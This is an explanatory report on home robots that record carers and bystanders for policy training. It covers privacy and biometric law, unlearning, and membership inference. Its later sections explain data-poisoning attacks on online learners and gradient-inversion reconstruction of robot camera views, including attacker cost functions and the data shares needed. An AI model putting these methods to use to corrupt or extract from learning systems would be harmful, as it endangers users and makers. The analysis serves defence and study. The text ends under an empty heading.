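Under German criminal law, recording someone's private speech without authority can also carry up to three years in prison, and taking pictures inside a home that violate a person's most intimate sphere is a separate offence. Neither offence has a general household exemption. A robot in plain view differs from a hidden microphone, and much would depend on what the carer knew and had accepted.

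In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state explicitly that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. It would keep the balancing test, with particular attention to children, and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the company had tried to avoid collecting it. The changes would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them. If adopted as proposed, they would strengthen the maker's argument that it has a legitimate interest, but the household exemption would still not cover the maker, and the carer could object only if she knew that she had been recorded.

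### Recording laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so in Chicago the carer has to rely on several narrower laws.

Federal law allows someone to record a private conversation if one party to it consents, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful. Most states have similar one-party rules, while about a dozen, including California, require consent from all parties. These laws concern speech, so they mostly don't apply to silent video inside a home, though separate rules cover voyeurism and recording in places such as changing rooms.

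When the daughter is at work, she isn't a party to the conversation between her father and the carer, so she can't authorise the recording even where the law requires only one party's consent. In New York, which has such a law, the father's consent would be enough if he understood what he was agreeing to. Illinois requires everyone's consent, but its eavesdropping law applies only to *surreptitious* recording, meaning recording by stealth, deception or concealment. The robot's maker could argue that a robot with visible cameras conceals nothing. The carer could reply that she knew about the cameras but not that the robot was storing her conversation or that a remote operator could hear it.

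### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, iris scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release from that person or their legally authorised representative. The daughter's click would therefore not count as the carer's release.

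The law is stricter than the GDPR about paperwork but easier on employers, because it lets them obtain a written release as a condition of employment. The agency could therefore require her to sign one, whereas in Germany the same pressure would cast doubt on whether she had consented freely. It is less clear whether a release that she signs for the agency would also protect the robot's maker.

People can sue without proving any further harm. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation. Even so, a maker that negligently scanned five visitors in each of 1,000 Illinois homes could owe $5 million.

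The act excludes photographs, and ordinary video of the carer is probably not a scan of her face geometry. The act is harder to apply when software measures a face without naming the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued because its software had converted his face, in photos his friends had uploaded, into a string of numbers to compare with users' faces. A federal appeals court held that the act protects non-users too, but ruled against him because the numbers could not identify him. On that reasoning, a robot that only detects that a face is present is much less likely to violate the act than one that stores a template to recognise the carer the next day.

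### Children in the United States

The federal children's privacy rule requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent if they are aimed at children under 13, or if their operators actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule already covered photos, video and audio of a child. It now also covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, face templates and gait patterns, and it forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

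Services must also obtain separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. This rule matters more for a maker that sells recordings than for one that trains its own policy. A labelling contractor that works only on the maker's instructions may not count as a third party.

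The first obstacle for the carer's son in Chicago is that the rule may not apply. A laundry robot is not aimed at children, and its maker might argue that it didn't know he was there, or that the robot collected data *about* him without his using the service. The claim that the maker didn't know becomes hard to sustain once a reviewer labels him "child" in an episode.

### The delivery-robot lawsuits

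Two lawsuits in Illinois raise similar questions about delivery robots. Oberoi reported in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face* that two customers filed proposed class actions against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics in Cook County on 9 October 2026. They allege that the robots' cameras and laser sensors measured customers' faces and hands in three dimensions when the customers collected their food, and that the robots also scan passers-by on the pavement.

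The complaint against Coco alleges that the company shares data from its robots with OpenAI for AI training, and the complaint against Serve alleges that that company licenses video and laser data to others who train their own models. The two men had ordered through DoorDash and Uber Eats, and they say they had not asked for robot delivery, according to TechRadar's *Sidewalk surveillance*.

No court has tested these allegations, and both companies deny them. Coco says it has "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and therefore never shared any. Serve says its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely, and that its systems are "not designed to identify individuals or create biometric profiles". If the cases proceed, Illinois judges may decide whether a navigation sensor's measurements of a face count as a scan of face geometry. Their decision would affect home robots too, since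 many also measure depth.

### San Mateo County and China

Rules written for humanoid robots have so far mostly addressed other dangers. San Mateo County in California approved a resolution on commercial humanoid robots in August 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists its measures as permits, emergency kill switches, fire safety measures and tracking job losses. The carer would not learn from any of these measures whether a robot was recording her.

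Two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on companionship humanoids in July 2026. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) links it to public attention around a new range of robots from UBTech. UBTech says those robots recognise more than 20 emotions, so visitors may have reason to ask about emotion recognition as well as video storage. The initiative is not a law, but China's Personal Information Protection Law is binding. Like the GDPR, that law exempts individuals who handle information for family purposes, but not companies that handle it for their own purposes. It also requires a parent's consent for data about children under 14.

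### What bystanders notice and want

Most of the evidence about bystanders comes from fixed cameras and smart speakers. Studies often find that people do not know what a device collects. In the review by Saqib and colleagues, 16 of the 63 papers reported that bystanders had little opportunity to consent or felt unable to refuse. Nineteen reported that bystanders feared owners would spy on them, while only eight reported distrust of manufacturers. Researchers have often asked about the camera's owner, so these counts don't show that bystanders care less about training than about spying by owners. The sample also leans towards rich countries. Of the 39 papers that said where their participants came from, 17 recruited only in the United States.

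*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a British study, is the closest to the carer's situation. It draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers, including carers and nannies, that averaged 74 minutes each. All had encountered smart cameras or speakers with AI features both at work and at home, and all were worried about cameras in employers' homes. Several migrant workers felt unable to refuse a job in a heavily monitored house because they feared losing work, endangering their visa or being blacklisted by an agency. Contracts sometimes mentioned only "CCTV" and left out sound detection and how long recordings were kept.

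Some participants discovered voice histories that earlier workers had left on the employer's speaker. One asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Participants wanted contracts to specify what the employer would record, and several wanted the recordings deleted when the job ended. But some valued camera footage as evidence in disputes or as proof that they had done their work well, so a carer might want the family to keep a recording but not want the robot's maker to train on it.

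He and colleagues recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, and did not interview employers or agencies. Their 18 interviews show how consent can come to exist in name only, but not how often that happens. None of the interviews concerned a robot whose data was used to train a shared policy.

Fewer studies have looked at robots. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study of privacy and security concerns about social robots in the home, notes that earlier research had mostly examined acceptance and trust among particular groups, such as elderly users. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) tested a robot with families and took more care than a commercial product might. The researchers explained when the robot would take pictures, agreed with each family where it could go, did part of the image processing locally and provided privacy switches. Some participants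 still found it intrusive, even though these families had volunteered.

### Lights, announcements and blurring

A light on the robot can show the carer that a camera is on, but it does not give her a way to refuse. Saqib and colleagues found that people confuse "off" with "standby", and that complicated signals make the confusion worse. NEO's coloured ear rings indicate an operator, but they don't show whether the recording will be used for training. A light is also useless to someone who can't see it, a problem that *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) raises in a study of people with visual impairments around service robots.

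A spoken announcement would reach more people. When someone arrives, the robot could say that it is saving video for training and that anyone can tell it to stop. Repeated announcements would irritate residents, though, and could distress someone with dementia. The robot would also have to make the announcement before it starts recording, or it could film a carer in the hall before she has been informed.

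Blurring faces limits what a reviewer can see, and the software can do it without recognising who the person is. However, it has to blur the face in nearly every frame. If the robot stores ten frames a second and a carer is in view for ten minutes, it stores 6,000 frames of her. Software that blurred her face in 99% of them would leave it visible in 60. Even if her face were blurred in every frame, her uniform and regular arrival time could identify her.

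The maker could instead record less detail. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) asked 149 people about camera resolution while a robot was moving around, and found that their preferences changed with its distance from them. One fixed setting would therefore not suit everybody all the time. Low resolution may also be good enough for crossing a room but not for picking up a pill.

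### Recognising someone in order to leave them out

The carer might ask the maker to exclude recordings of her from the training data. To do this automatically, the robot would have to recognise her, which normally means storing a template of her face or voice. She would therefore have to provide data more sensitive than the recordings she wanted to exclude. The robot would also have to compare other people with her template to check that they were not her.

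In a summary of its video guidelines, the EDPB (2026) describes the same problem in a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the hotel also needs consent from all the other guests it monitors, because the system has to examine their faces too. For voice assistants, the EDPB advises running recognition only when a user asks for it, for example by saying "identification", instead of analysing every voice in the room. That works for unlocking a diary, but not for a refusal that has to take effect whenever the carer is in view.

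The carer could refuse without biometrics by carrying a tag or using a phone app that broadcasts her refusal. Saqib and colleagues warn that such schemes depend on people having a phone, and may do little where one side has much more power. A physical button would be simpler. She could press it on arrival, without an account, and the robot could keep making the beds but save nothing for training until she left. The daughter would have to accept that a visitor can change a setting on her robot, and the carer would need to be confident that nobody would hold it against her.

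The most protective default would discard every episode in which the software detects anyone other than a consenting user who has identified themselves for that session or, more strictly, every episode with any person in it. Neither version requires the robot to recognise people who refuse. The maker would lose recordings of robots working around people, which are valuable because a robot has to learn not to bump into a frail man or his carer. It could replace many of them with recordings of paid, consenting participants, but these would be less varied than recordings from thousands of homes.

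### Scenes without identities

Makers can reasonably argue that training a policy doesn't require identifying the people in a scene. To fold a shirt, a policy needs data on where the sleeves are and how the cloth moves, and the name of the person standing behind the table doesn't help. Serve makes a similar defence in Illinois, saying that its robots use sensors to navigate and not to identify anyone.

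The argument is strongest under biometric law. If the robot never creates a face or voice template, the maker may have nothing that the Illinois act covers. The GDPR likewise treats photographs as biometric data only when a company processes them by technical means that allow it to identify or authenticate a person. But the definition of personal data is much broader. In *Ryneš*, the images counted as personal data because they made it possible to identify people, and the police did identify people from a recording that nobody had watched live. A maker that uploads clear video of the carer is processing her personal data even if it never tries to identify her.

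The argument holds under both laws only if, before the maker takes its copy of the recording, the robot removes people thoroughly enough that nobody can reasonably identify them. Blurring the picture for labellers while keeping the original doesn't meet that condition. Removing the carer's face isn't enough either if the recording keeps her voice or is linked to a customer's address and the time of her shift. If the maker keeps data that identifies her, it also has to deal with any later request to erase it, which is harder once the policy has trained on it.

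How much the maker loses by removing people from the recordings depends on the chore. If a carer passes the door while the robot is making the bed, the robot can crop her out and lose almost no useful data. But when it hands her a towel, the policy has to learn partly from where her hands are and when she takes hold. The robot could replace her with a moving outline before uploading the episode, but the maker would have to test whether a policy trained on outlines is still safe around real people.

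## Removing a person's data from a trained policy

Suppose the carer learns after six months that the robot has been saving video of her mornings with the father, and she asks the maker to delete it. The maker can erase the videos from its training store and tell its labelling contractor to do the same. By then it may have retrained the policy dozens of times. Each round adjusted the policy's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, partly in response to her recordings, and erasing the videos doesn't undo those changes. *Unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

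### What someone could recover from the weights

A model has *memorised* a training example if it can reproduce details specific to that example, and an *extraction* attack recovers those details. Researchers have extracted training text from language models, and image generators sometimes copy training pictures. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) cites a finding that as many as 2% of the images one model generated duplicated its training data. The paper is about robot policies that build each movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It compares their memorised actions to a lookup table and notes that memorisation in robotics had received little study.

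A robot policy outputs movements rather than images, so if it had memorised the morning when the carer took a towel from the robot, the most likely sign would be the robot repeating the same arm movement. No published experiment appears to have recovered an image of a person or a room from a trained robot policy's weights, so the evidence that training data can be extracted comes from language and image models.

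Recovering images is easier during training. To keep recordings at home, a maker could have each robot compute how its data would change the weights and send only those changes, called *gradients*. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, reconstructed camera views from such gradients and recovered the robot's actions almost perfectly. The images were rough, with a typical pixel off by about 11% of the brightness range. The attack needs a separate gradient for every step, in order, so combining gradients from many steps or robots before they reach the server would make it harder.

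A policy adapted to one household can reveal a user's habits without any attack. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* that anyone who runs such a policy can learn these habits, such as what the user likes for dinner, by watching the robot. They give each user a key, and without the right key the robot falls back on its general behaviour. Personal adaptations are also easy to delete when they are kept out of the shared weights.

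### Testing whether a recording was in the training set

*Membership inference* means working out whether a model trained on a given recording. For a robot policy, the tester feeds in the recorded images and instruction and compares the policy's action, â, with the recorded one, a:

score = −‖â − a‖₁

This is the negative of the total difference between the two actions, so a closer match gives a higher score. Policies usually match episodes they trained on more closely than new ones.

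Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested these attacks on three VLAs. They trained each on half the episodes in a set of simulated tasks and kept the other half for comparison. The table gives the chance that a test scores a random training example above a random unseen one, averaged over four sets of tasks. Guessing would give 0.50.

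| Test | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error at a single moment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Action error over a whole episode | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness of the policy's movements over an episode | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

None of these tests requires access to the weights. The smoothness test doesn't even need the recorded actions, but it worked well only on OpenVLA.

These policies trained on very little data. For one set of tasks, OpenVLA trained on 3.2 million single-moment examples taken from 216 episodes, so its training repeated each episode many times. A fleet of 96 laboratory robots produced 9,834 episodes in a day. Training on that much data might use each recording only a few times, in which case the policy should memorise less. Training methods that replay selected clips, as Collective Experience Learning does, may increase memorisation of those clips.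 A tester could also pool evidence from many recordings of one household. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) pooled only five samples and scored above 0.8 on a model that handles images and text.

The carer could not run the test, because she has no copy of the recording. A regulator could, but would have to allow for false alarms. When the action-error test was set to wrongly flag 1% of moments OpenVLA had not been trained on, it caught about 70% of the moments it had been trained on.

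Reducing the leak made the robot worse at its tasks in most of Peng and colleagues' experiments. The best compromise randomly switched off parts of OpenVLA's network while it acted. On one set of tasks, this lowered the single-moment score from about 0.92 to 0.72 and the success rate from roughly 70% to 67.2%. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect training, is a more principled defence, but the maker has to apply it before the carer complains.

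### Retraining without the household

The surest way to remove a recording's influence is to train again without it. *Exact unlearning* is meant to achieve this with less computation. In the best-known method, SISA, the maker splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To delete data, the maker retrains only the models whose shards contained it. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) note in *VLA-Forget* that such methods require changes to the original training, so a maker can't add them afterwards.

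With 20 equal shards and each household's recordings confined to one, a single deletion means retraining 5% of the system. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 100 households picked at random ask in the same month, the chance that a given shard is untouched is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average the maker would retrain 19.9 of the 20 models. Even 14 requests would affect about half of them. In a fleet of 10,000 homes, 100 requests would come from only 1% of customers.

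Using more shards would reduce the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, the same 100 requests would affect about 95 of them, or 9.5%. But each model would then learn from only ten homes, which defeats the purpose of collecting varied data from a fleet.

Combining the models' outputs is also difficult for a robot, because if half the models steer the arm left around a cup and half steer it right, the averaged movement may hit the cup. Running 20 copies of OpenVLA, which has seven billion weights, would take 20 times the computation for each movement. The maker could instead train a small add-on module for each shard on top of a shared base model, provided the base had never been trained on household data.

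### Editing the weights

*Approximate unlearning* changes the existing weights instead of retraining from an earlier point. Ranjan and Polyzou's method, VLA-Forget, starts with examples of what the policy should forget, what it should keep, and similar cases that it should still handle correctly. It then adjusts selected parts of the network to minimise

L_retain + λ₁·L_feat − λ₂·L_forget − λ₃·L_mismatch

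L_retain is the error on examples of behaviour worth keeping, and L_feat measures how far the network's internal representations of those examples have shifted. L_forget is the error on the examples to forget, and L_mismatch measures how far the policy's responses to them have moved from the original responses. These last two terms have minus signs, so training increases them. The λs set the weight of each term.

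On recordings from real robots, simply raising OpenVLA's error on the unwanted examples gave a forgetting score of 93, but the policy then succeeded at only 40% of its tasks. VLA-Forget achieved the same score with 78% success. Some of the forgetting was lost when the weights were stored at lower precision, as a maker might do to fit a policy on a robot's computer. The score fell to 88, and the rate of unsafe or disallowed behaviour rose from 5% to 8%.

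VLA-Forget is designed to suppress a particular behaviour or concept, such as grasping a red cup when the instruction says blue. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses "unlearning" for removing recurring mistakes. The carer is instead asking for her data to be removed. The policy probably learned ordinary ways of making a bed from her mornings and from other households, so a policy trained without her data would still make beds.

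This makes removal hard to verify. The right comparison is with a policy retrained without the carer's recordings, but a maker that had such a policy would use it instead of editing the old one. A membership test can expose a failure, but passing it proves only that the policy resists that test. The editing can also go too far. If the policy does worse on recordings of the carer's mornings than on recordings it has never seen, the difference suggests that someone removed her data. Ranjan and Polyzou offer no guarantee of erasure, and they leave open whether their method removes knowledge or mainly hides it. They also warn that repeated removal requests could gradually make a policy less reliable, which matters for a fleet that receives requests every week.

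### When European law treats a policy as personal data

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the carer can demand erasure if the maker processed her data unlawfully, or if she objects and the maker has no overriding grounds to continue. This right clearly covers identifiable video. It covers the weights only if they still contain personal data.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Storing numbers instead of records does not by itself make a model anonymous. Regulators have to consider all the means that the maker or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They judge each model separately and cannot rely on the maker's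 word alone.

A robot maker could argue that arm movements reveal nothing about the carer, and it would help that nobody has demonstrated extracting images from a policy. But membership inference has been nearly perfect on small datasets, which weakens the argument because the EDPB lists it among the attacks a maker may need to test for. If each robot stores a copy of the policy, the maker also can't treat it as an internal model that only employees can reach, because thousands of customers physically possess the weights.

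If the maker trained the policy unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. But if the finished policy is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, so the earlier violation should not affect its later use. The carer could therefore get her videos deleted while the maker lawfully keeps the policy trained on them.

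### The Alexa case and US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission has several times required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC had charged Ring with, among other things, letting any employee or contractor watch private videos.

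The government's case over Alexa, announced the same day as the Ring action, had a weaker outcome. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon kept their voice recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default and used such recordings to improve Alexa. Children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training. Amazon said it kept them to answer requests, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that none of these purposes justified keeping recordings forever.

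The complaint also alleged that deletion didn't work as Amazon described it. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but only hid the transcript from the parent, and could go on using it to improve its products. Amazon also kept some users' location data after they had asked it to delete it. It found this problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings, though roughly half had no business need for it.

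Amazon denied breaking the law but settled for a $25 million civil penalty. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required it to:

- delete children's personal information from profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again;
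- delete voice recordings, transcripts and location data when users ask, and children's information when parents ask;
- stop misrepresenting how it keeps and deletes these data, and tell users about the case and their options;
- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years.

Amazon may not use deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. The FTC announced that Amazon would be "prohibited from using such data to train its algorithms". But the order expressly lets Amazon keep using data products it created before the deletion, so Amazon did not have to delete or retrain speech models already trained on children's recordings.

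### Carrying out a deletion order after many retraining rounds

A robot maker could obey an order to delete a whole policy by erasing every version trained on the improperly kept recordings and sending its robots the last version trained before those recordings were used. Customers would lose any later improvements, and the maker would have to make sure that robots that had been offline didn't keep the erased versions. If it had used any of those versions to train a smaller policy, it would probably have to delete that too.

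Removing only the carer's influence takes more preparation. Suppose her recordings entered the training data in round 3 of 40, and each round started from the previous weights. The maker would have to restore the version from round 2 and repeat 38 rounds without her data. This would require the saved weights, all the other recordings and a list of the episode numbers used in each round, which the maker could keep after deleting her videos. It would also have to retrain supporting models that learned from her episodes, such as a critic that scores movements.

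Even a perfect repeat of the training without her data would not remove all of her influence. Policies trained on recordings of her mornings went on to act in other homes, and the recordings from those homes reflect what the robots did. The Alexa order's definition of a data product includes "derived data", but applying that term to every later episode from the fleet would mean deleting most of the stored training data. A regulator concerned with proportionality would probably not go that far.

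The lawyer Kathleen McGee's warning about undoing a model's training therefore applies to a policy that a maker has updated continuously without keeping records. A maker can do much better by regularly rebuilding the policy from a base model with no household data, using only the recordings it still stores. Deletions would then take effect at the next rebuild with little extra work, although the deleted recordings' indirect influence through other homes would remain.

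The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and using them, so that people can object before training. In Learning While Deploying, an episode was available for training after a median of 41 seconds. A 30-day wait would give the carer time to object, but only if someone told her about the recording during that time.

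## Poisoning a model that learns from a stream of data

If a policy trains on new recordings within minutes, the maker has little time to notice tampering. Most research on data poisoning concerns a fixed dataset, where the attacker has one chance to alter examples before the model trains. In *online learning*, the model keeps updating as data arrive, so an attacker can watch how it changes and choose the next bad examples accordingly. But new clean examples counteract the poisoning, so the attacker may have to keep adding bad ones to maintain its effect.

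Most of the theory concerns models far simpler than a robot policy, such as ones that sort inputs into two classes. It still helps us work out what would make a shared policy easier or harder to corrupt.

### Attacking the final model or every version

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In the *semi-online* setting, only the model at the end of training matters, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. In the *fully online* setting, people use the model while it learns, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible over the whole period. A robot fleet resembles both, because households use every released version but not the versions in between.

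The attacker in this study knows the training method, any defences and the whole stream in advance, and can alter up to K examples. In tests on streams of 400 examples, the final model was easier to corrupt than the whole sequence of models. The best time to attack depended on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each example moves the model. When the rate was constant or fell slowly, the strongest attacks on the final model altered examples near the end of the stream. When it fell quickly, they altered examples near the start, and the model was especially vulnerable because it depended heavily on those few examples. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the model over many recent steps, but they did not test this.

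### Poisoning as a control problem

A real attacker cannot see future data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore studied one who sees each example only when it arrives, may alter it, and then observes the updated model. They treat this as a control problem, like steering a ship through changing currents without wasting fuel. At every step the attacker pays

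cost = λ · (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal. The aim is a low total cost over time, with later steps counting slightly less.

The attacker plans a series of alterations, using past examples as a stand-in for future ones. The attacker carries out only the first alteration, observes the result and plans again. In one test, a model estimated the centres of two clusters of points while the attacker tried to push them apart. Over 500 steps, the attacker's loss, which the attacker tries to minimise, was 3,643 when the data was left alone and 1,265 under the planned attack. An attacker who knew all the future data did hardly better, at 1,256, so keeping upcoming data secret would have protected the model very little.

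The planner made large alterations early, then small ones to keep the model where it was. A *greedy* attacker, which minimised only the immediate cost, never made the large early alterations and ended at 3,372.

### The point at which accuracy collapses

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how far an attacker can push a simple model in the long run. The *teacher* in their analysis is the true rule, which gives every input its correct label. The *student* is the model that learns from the stream, using each batch of examples once. The attacker intercepts the batches and changes the labels to steer the student towards a *target*, a different rule of the attacker's choosing:

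altered label = (1 − a) · correct label + a · target label

With a = 0 the label stays correct, and with a = 1 the attacker replaces it completely. The attacker incurs one penalty for the gap between the student and the target, and another, proportional to C·a², for altering labels. C sets how heavily altering labels is penalized, so a high value could represent an attacker who has to be subtle to avoid detection.

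Suppose the student is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the batches are very large. If the labels are a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target, the student ends up the same fraction of the way. In the long run the attacker therefore minimises

C·a² + (1 − a)²

and the minimum is at a = 1/(C + 1). With C = 4, the student ends 0.2 of the way to the target. With C = 1, it ends halfway.

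If the attacker wants to flip the labels, the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, and the student's outputs change sign when it passes the halfway point. A student that is a fraction d of the way to the target gives the correct output multiplied by 1 − 2d. At C = 4 this factor is 0.6, so the outputs are weaker but have the right sign, and the student still classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.8, the student is 0.56 of the way to the target and the factor is about −0.11, so it gets everything wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero as C drops below 1, so a maker that monitored only accuracy would have no warning as the student approached that point.

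### Why small batches help the attacker

For batches of P examples, Margiotta and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker who applies the same a to every label in a batch. On average, the student ends up this far towards the target:

d = 1 / ((P/(P + 2)) · C + 1)

| Batch size | Distance to target, C = 1 | Distance to target, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
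| Very large | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When examples arrive one at a time, the attacker can make large changes to the labels that move the student most and barely change the others. In a large batch, these differences between examples average out. At C = 1, the average alteration is 0.25 for batches of one and 0.5 for very large batches, yet the student moves further with batches of one. Small batches also make the student fluctuate, so its average accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing at one point.

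Large batches lose this advantage if the attacker can alter each label separately. The student then ends up 1/(C/3 + 1) of the way to the target, or 0.75 of the way when C = 1, regardless of batch size. This matters for robots because a household influences each of its episodes separately, even if the maker later trains on them in large batches.

This greedy attacker did almost as well as one who knew the future, whereas the greedy attacker tested by Zhang and colleagues did poorly. An important difference is that Margiotta and colleagues had their attacker consider the effect on the next version of the student, and gave that effect enough weight to stand in for the effects on all later versions.

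### Tests on digits and photographs

The same team tested greedy attacks on real images. In one task, a logistic regression, which is close to the linear student, and LeNet, a small neural network, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as 1s or 7s. In the other, two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, classified small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset as cats or dogs. Both larger networks had already been trained on a large image collection, and only their last layer kept learning during the attack.

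All four models moved towards the target as C fell, and their accuracy collapsed once the attack was strong enough. Smaller batches made the attacks more effective. The results did not match the theory exactly, and some models withstood the attacks better than others. For example, a training setting that keeps weights small prevented the photograph models from fully reaching the target even under very strong attacks.

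The photograph tests are the closer parallel to a robot policy, which also usually starts from a large pretrained model. But telling cats from dogs is much simpler than choosing a sequence of arm movements. The attacker also had unusual advantages, since it could intercept every batch, knew the learner's current weights and faced no defences.

### An attacker with a small share of the data

A household can alter its own episodes but not other people's. The nearest case in the theory is an attacker who can change only a fraction ρ of the labels in each batch. Margiotta and colleagues found that the student then ends up, on average,

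d = 1 / ((P/(ρP + 2)) · C + 1)

of the way to the target. For large batches this is roughly ρ/(ρ + C). At C = 1, an attacker with 10% of the labels moves the student about 0.09 of the way, and one with 1% moves it about 0.01.

Under the formula, an attacker with 1% of the labels can reach the halfway point if C falls to 0.01, but only if the altered labels overshoot the target by a factor of 50. That is impossible if the label can only be "success" or "failure". If a cannot exceed 1, then in large batches the attacker can move a linear student at most a fraction ρ of the distance to the target, which is 1% of the distance for an attacker with 1% of the labels.

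In Learning While Deploying, the 16-robot system, about half of the training examples came from new recordings. If all 16 robots recorded equally, each supplied about 6% of the new data and 3% of all the training data. In a fleet of 10,000 homes with the same mixture, one household would supply about 0.005% of the training data. Its influence could be larger if the maker favours failures and corrections, because a hostile household could produce many of these.

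A much earlier result points the same way. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that computes the average of past network traffic and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can send traffic that is just close enough to be accepted, which gradually drags the average towards a real attack. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the expected shift never exceeds

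ν / (1 − ν)

times the radius within which the detector accepts traffic, however long the attacker keeps trying. A 5% share can shift the average by about 0.05 of the radius, and shifting it by a whole radius takes half of the data.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal traffic. If the shifted detector starts rejecting that traffic, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. A robot maker could have a similar problem if it used a policy that had already shifted to identify unusual episodes and automatically discarded them.

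*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies the same question for attackers who control a fixed share of a stream and adapt as they go. It computes guaranteed limits on the damage they can do, including for the simple problem of estimating an average. Such guarantees would be much harder to obtain for a policy with billions of weights.

### Old recordings and infrequent updates

How long the learner keeps old data matters most when an attacker controls much of the new data. Suppose the detector starts with n clean examples and the attacker supplies everything after that. Kloft and Laskov show that shifting the average by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) bad examples if the detector keeps all its data, but only nD if it keeps a fixed number of examples and drops old ones at random. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,000 bad examples if the detector keeps everything and 3,000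 if it drops old data.

A robot maker could likewise make its policy harder to shift by continuing to train on old, trusted recordings. But the policy would adapt more slowly to real changes in people's homes, and the people in those recordings may want them deleted. Old recordings help only if they are clean, since any poisoned ones will keep influencing every retraining round. The number of old recordings may matter less than how the maker samples from them. If new recordings always make up half of the training examples, adding more old ones does not reduce the influence of the new ones.

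The danger is greater when a model keeps no old examples. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a series of tasks this way. Its attacker has the data for only one task and no access to the trained model. A household's position is closer to this than to that of an attacker who can intercept the whole stream. Most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is bad. That assumption fails if a maker updates the policy on one customer's recordings alone, even if that customer has only a tiny part of the fleet.

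Infrequent updates make it harder for an attacker to adapt. A household would normally see only how its own robot behaves after each release, not the policy's weights. With monthly releases, it could observe the effect of its bad episodes only twelve times a year, and each release would also reflect changes from thousands of other homes. The maker would also have more time to inspect recordings. But updating less often doesn't reduce the household's share of the data, and it does little to stop an attack that works without feedback.

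### When a small share is enough

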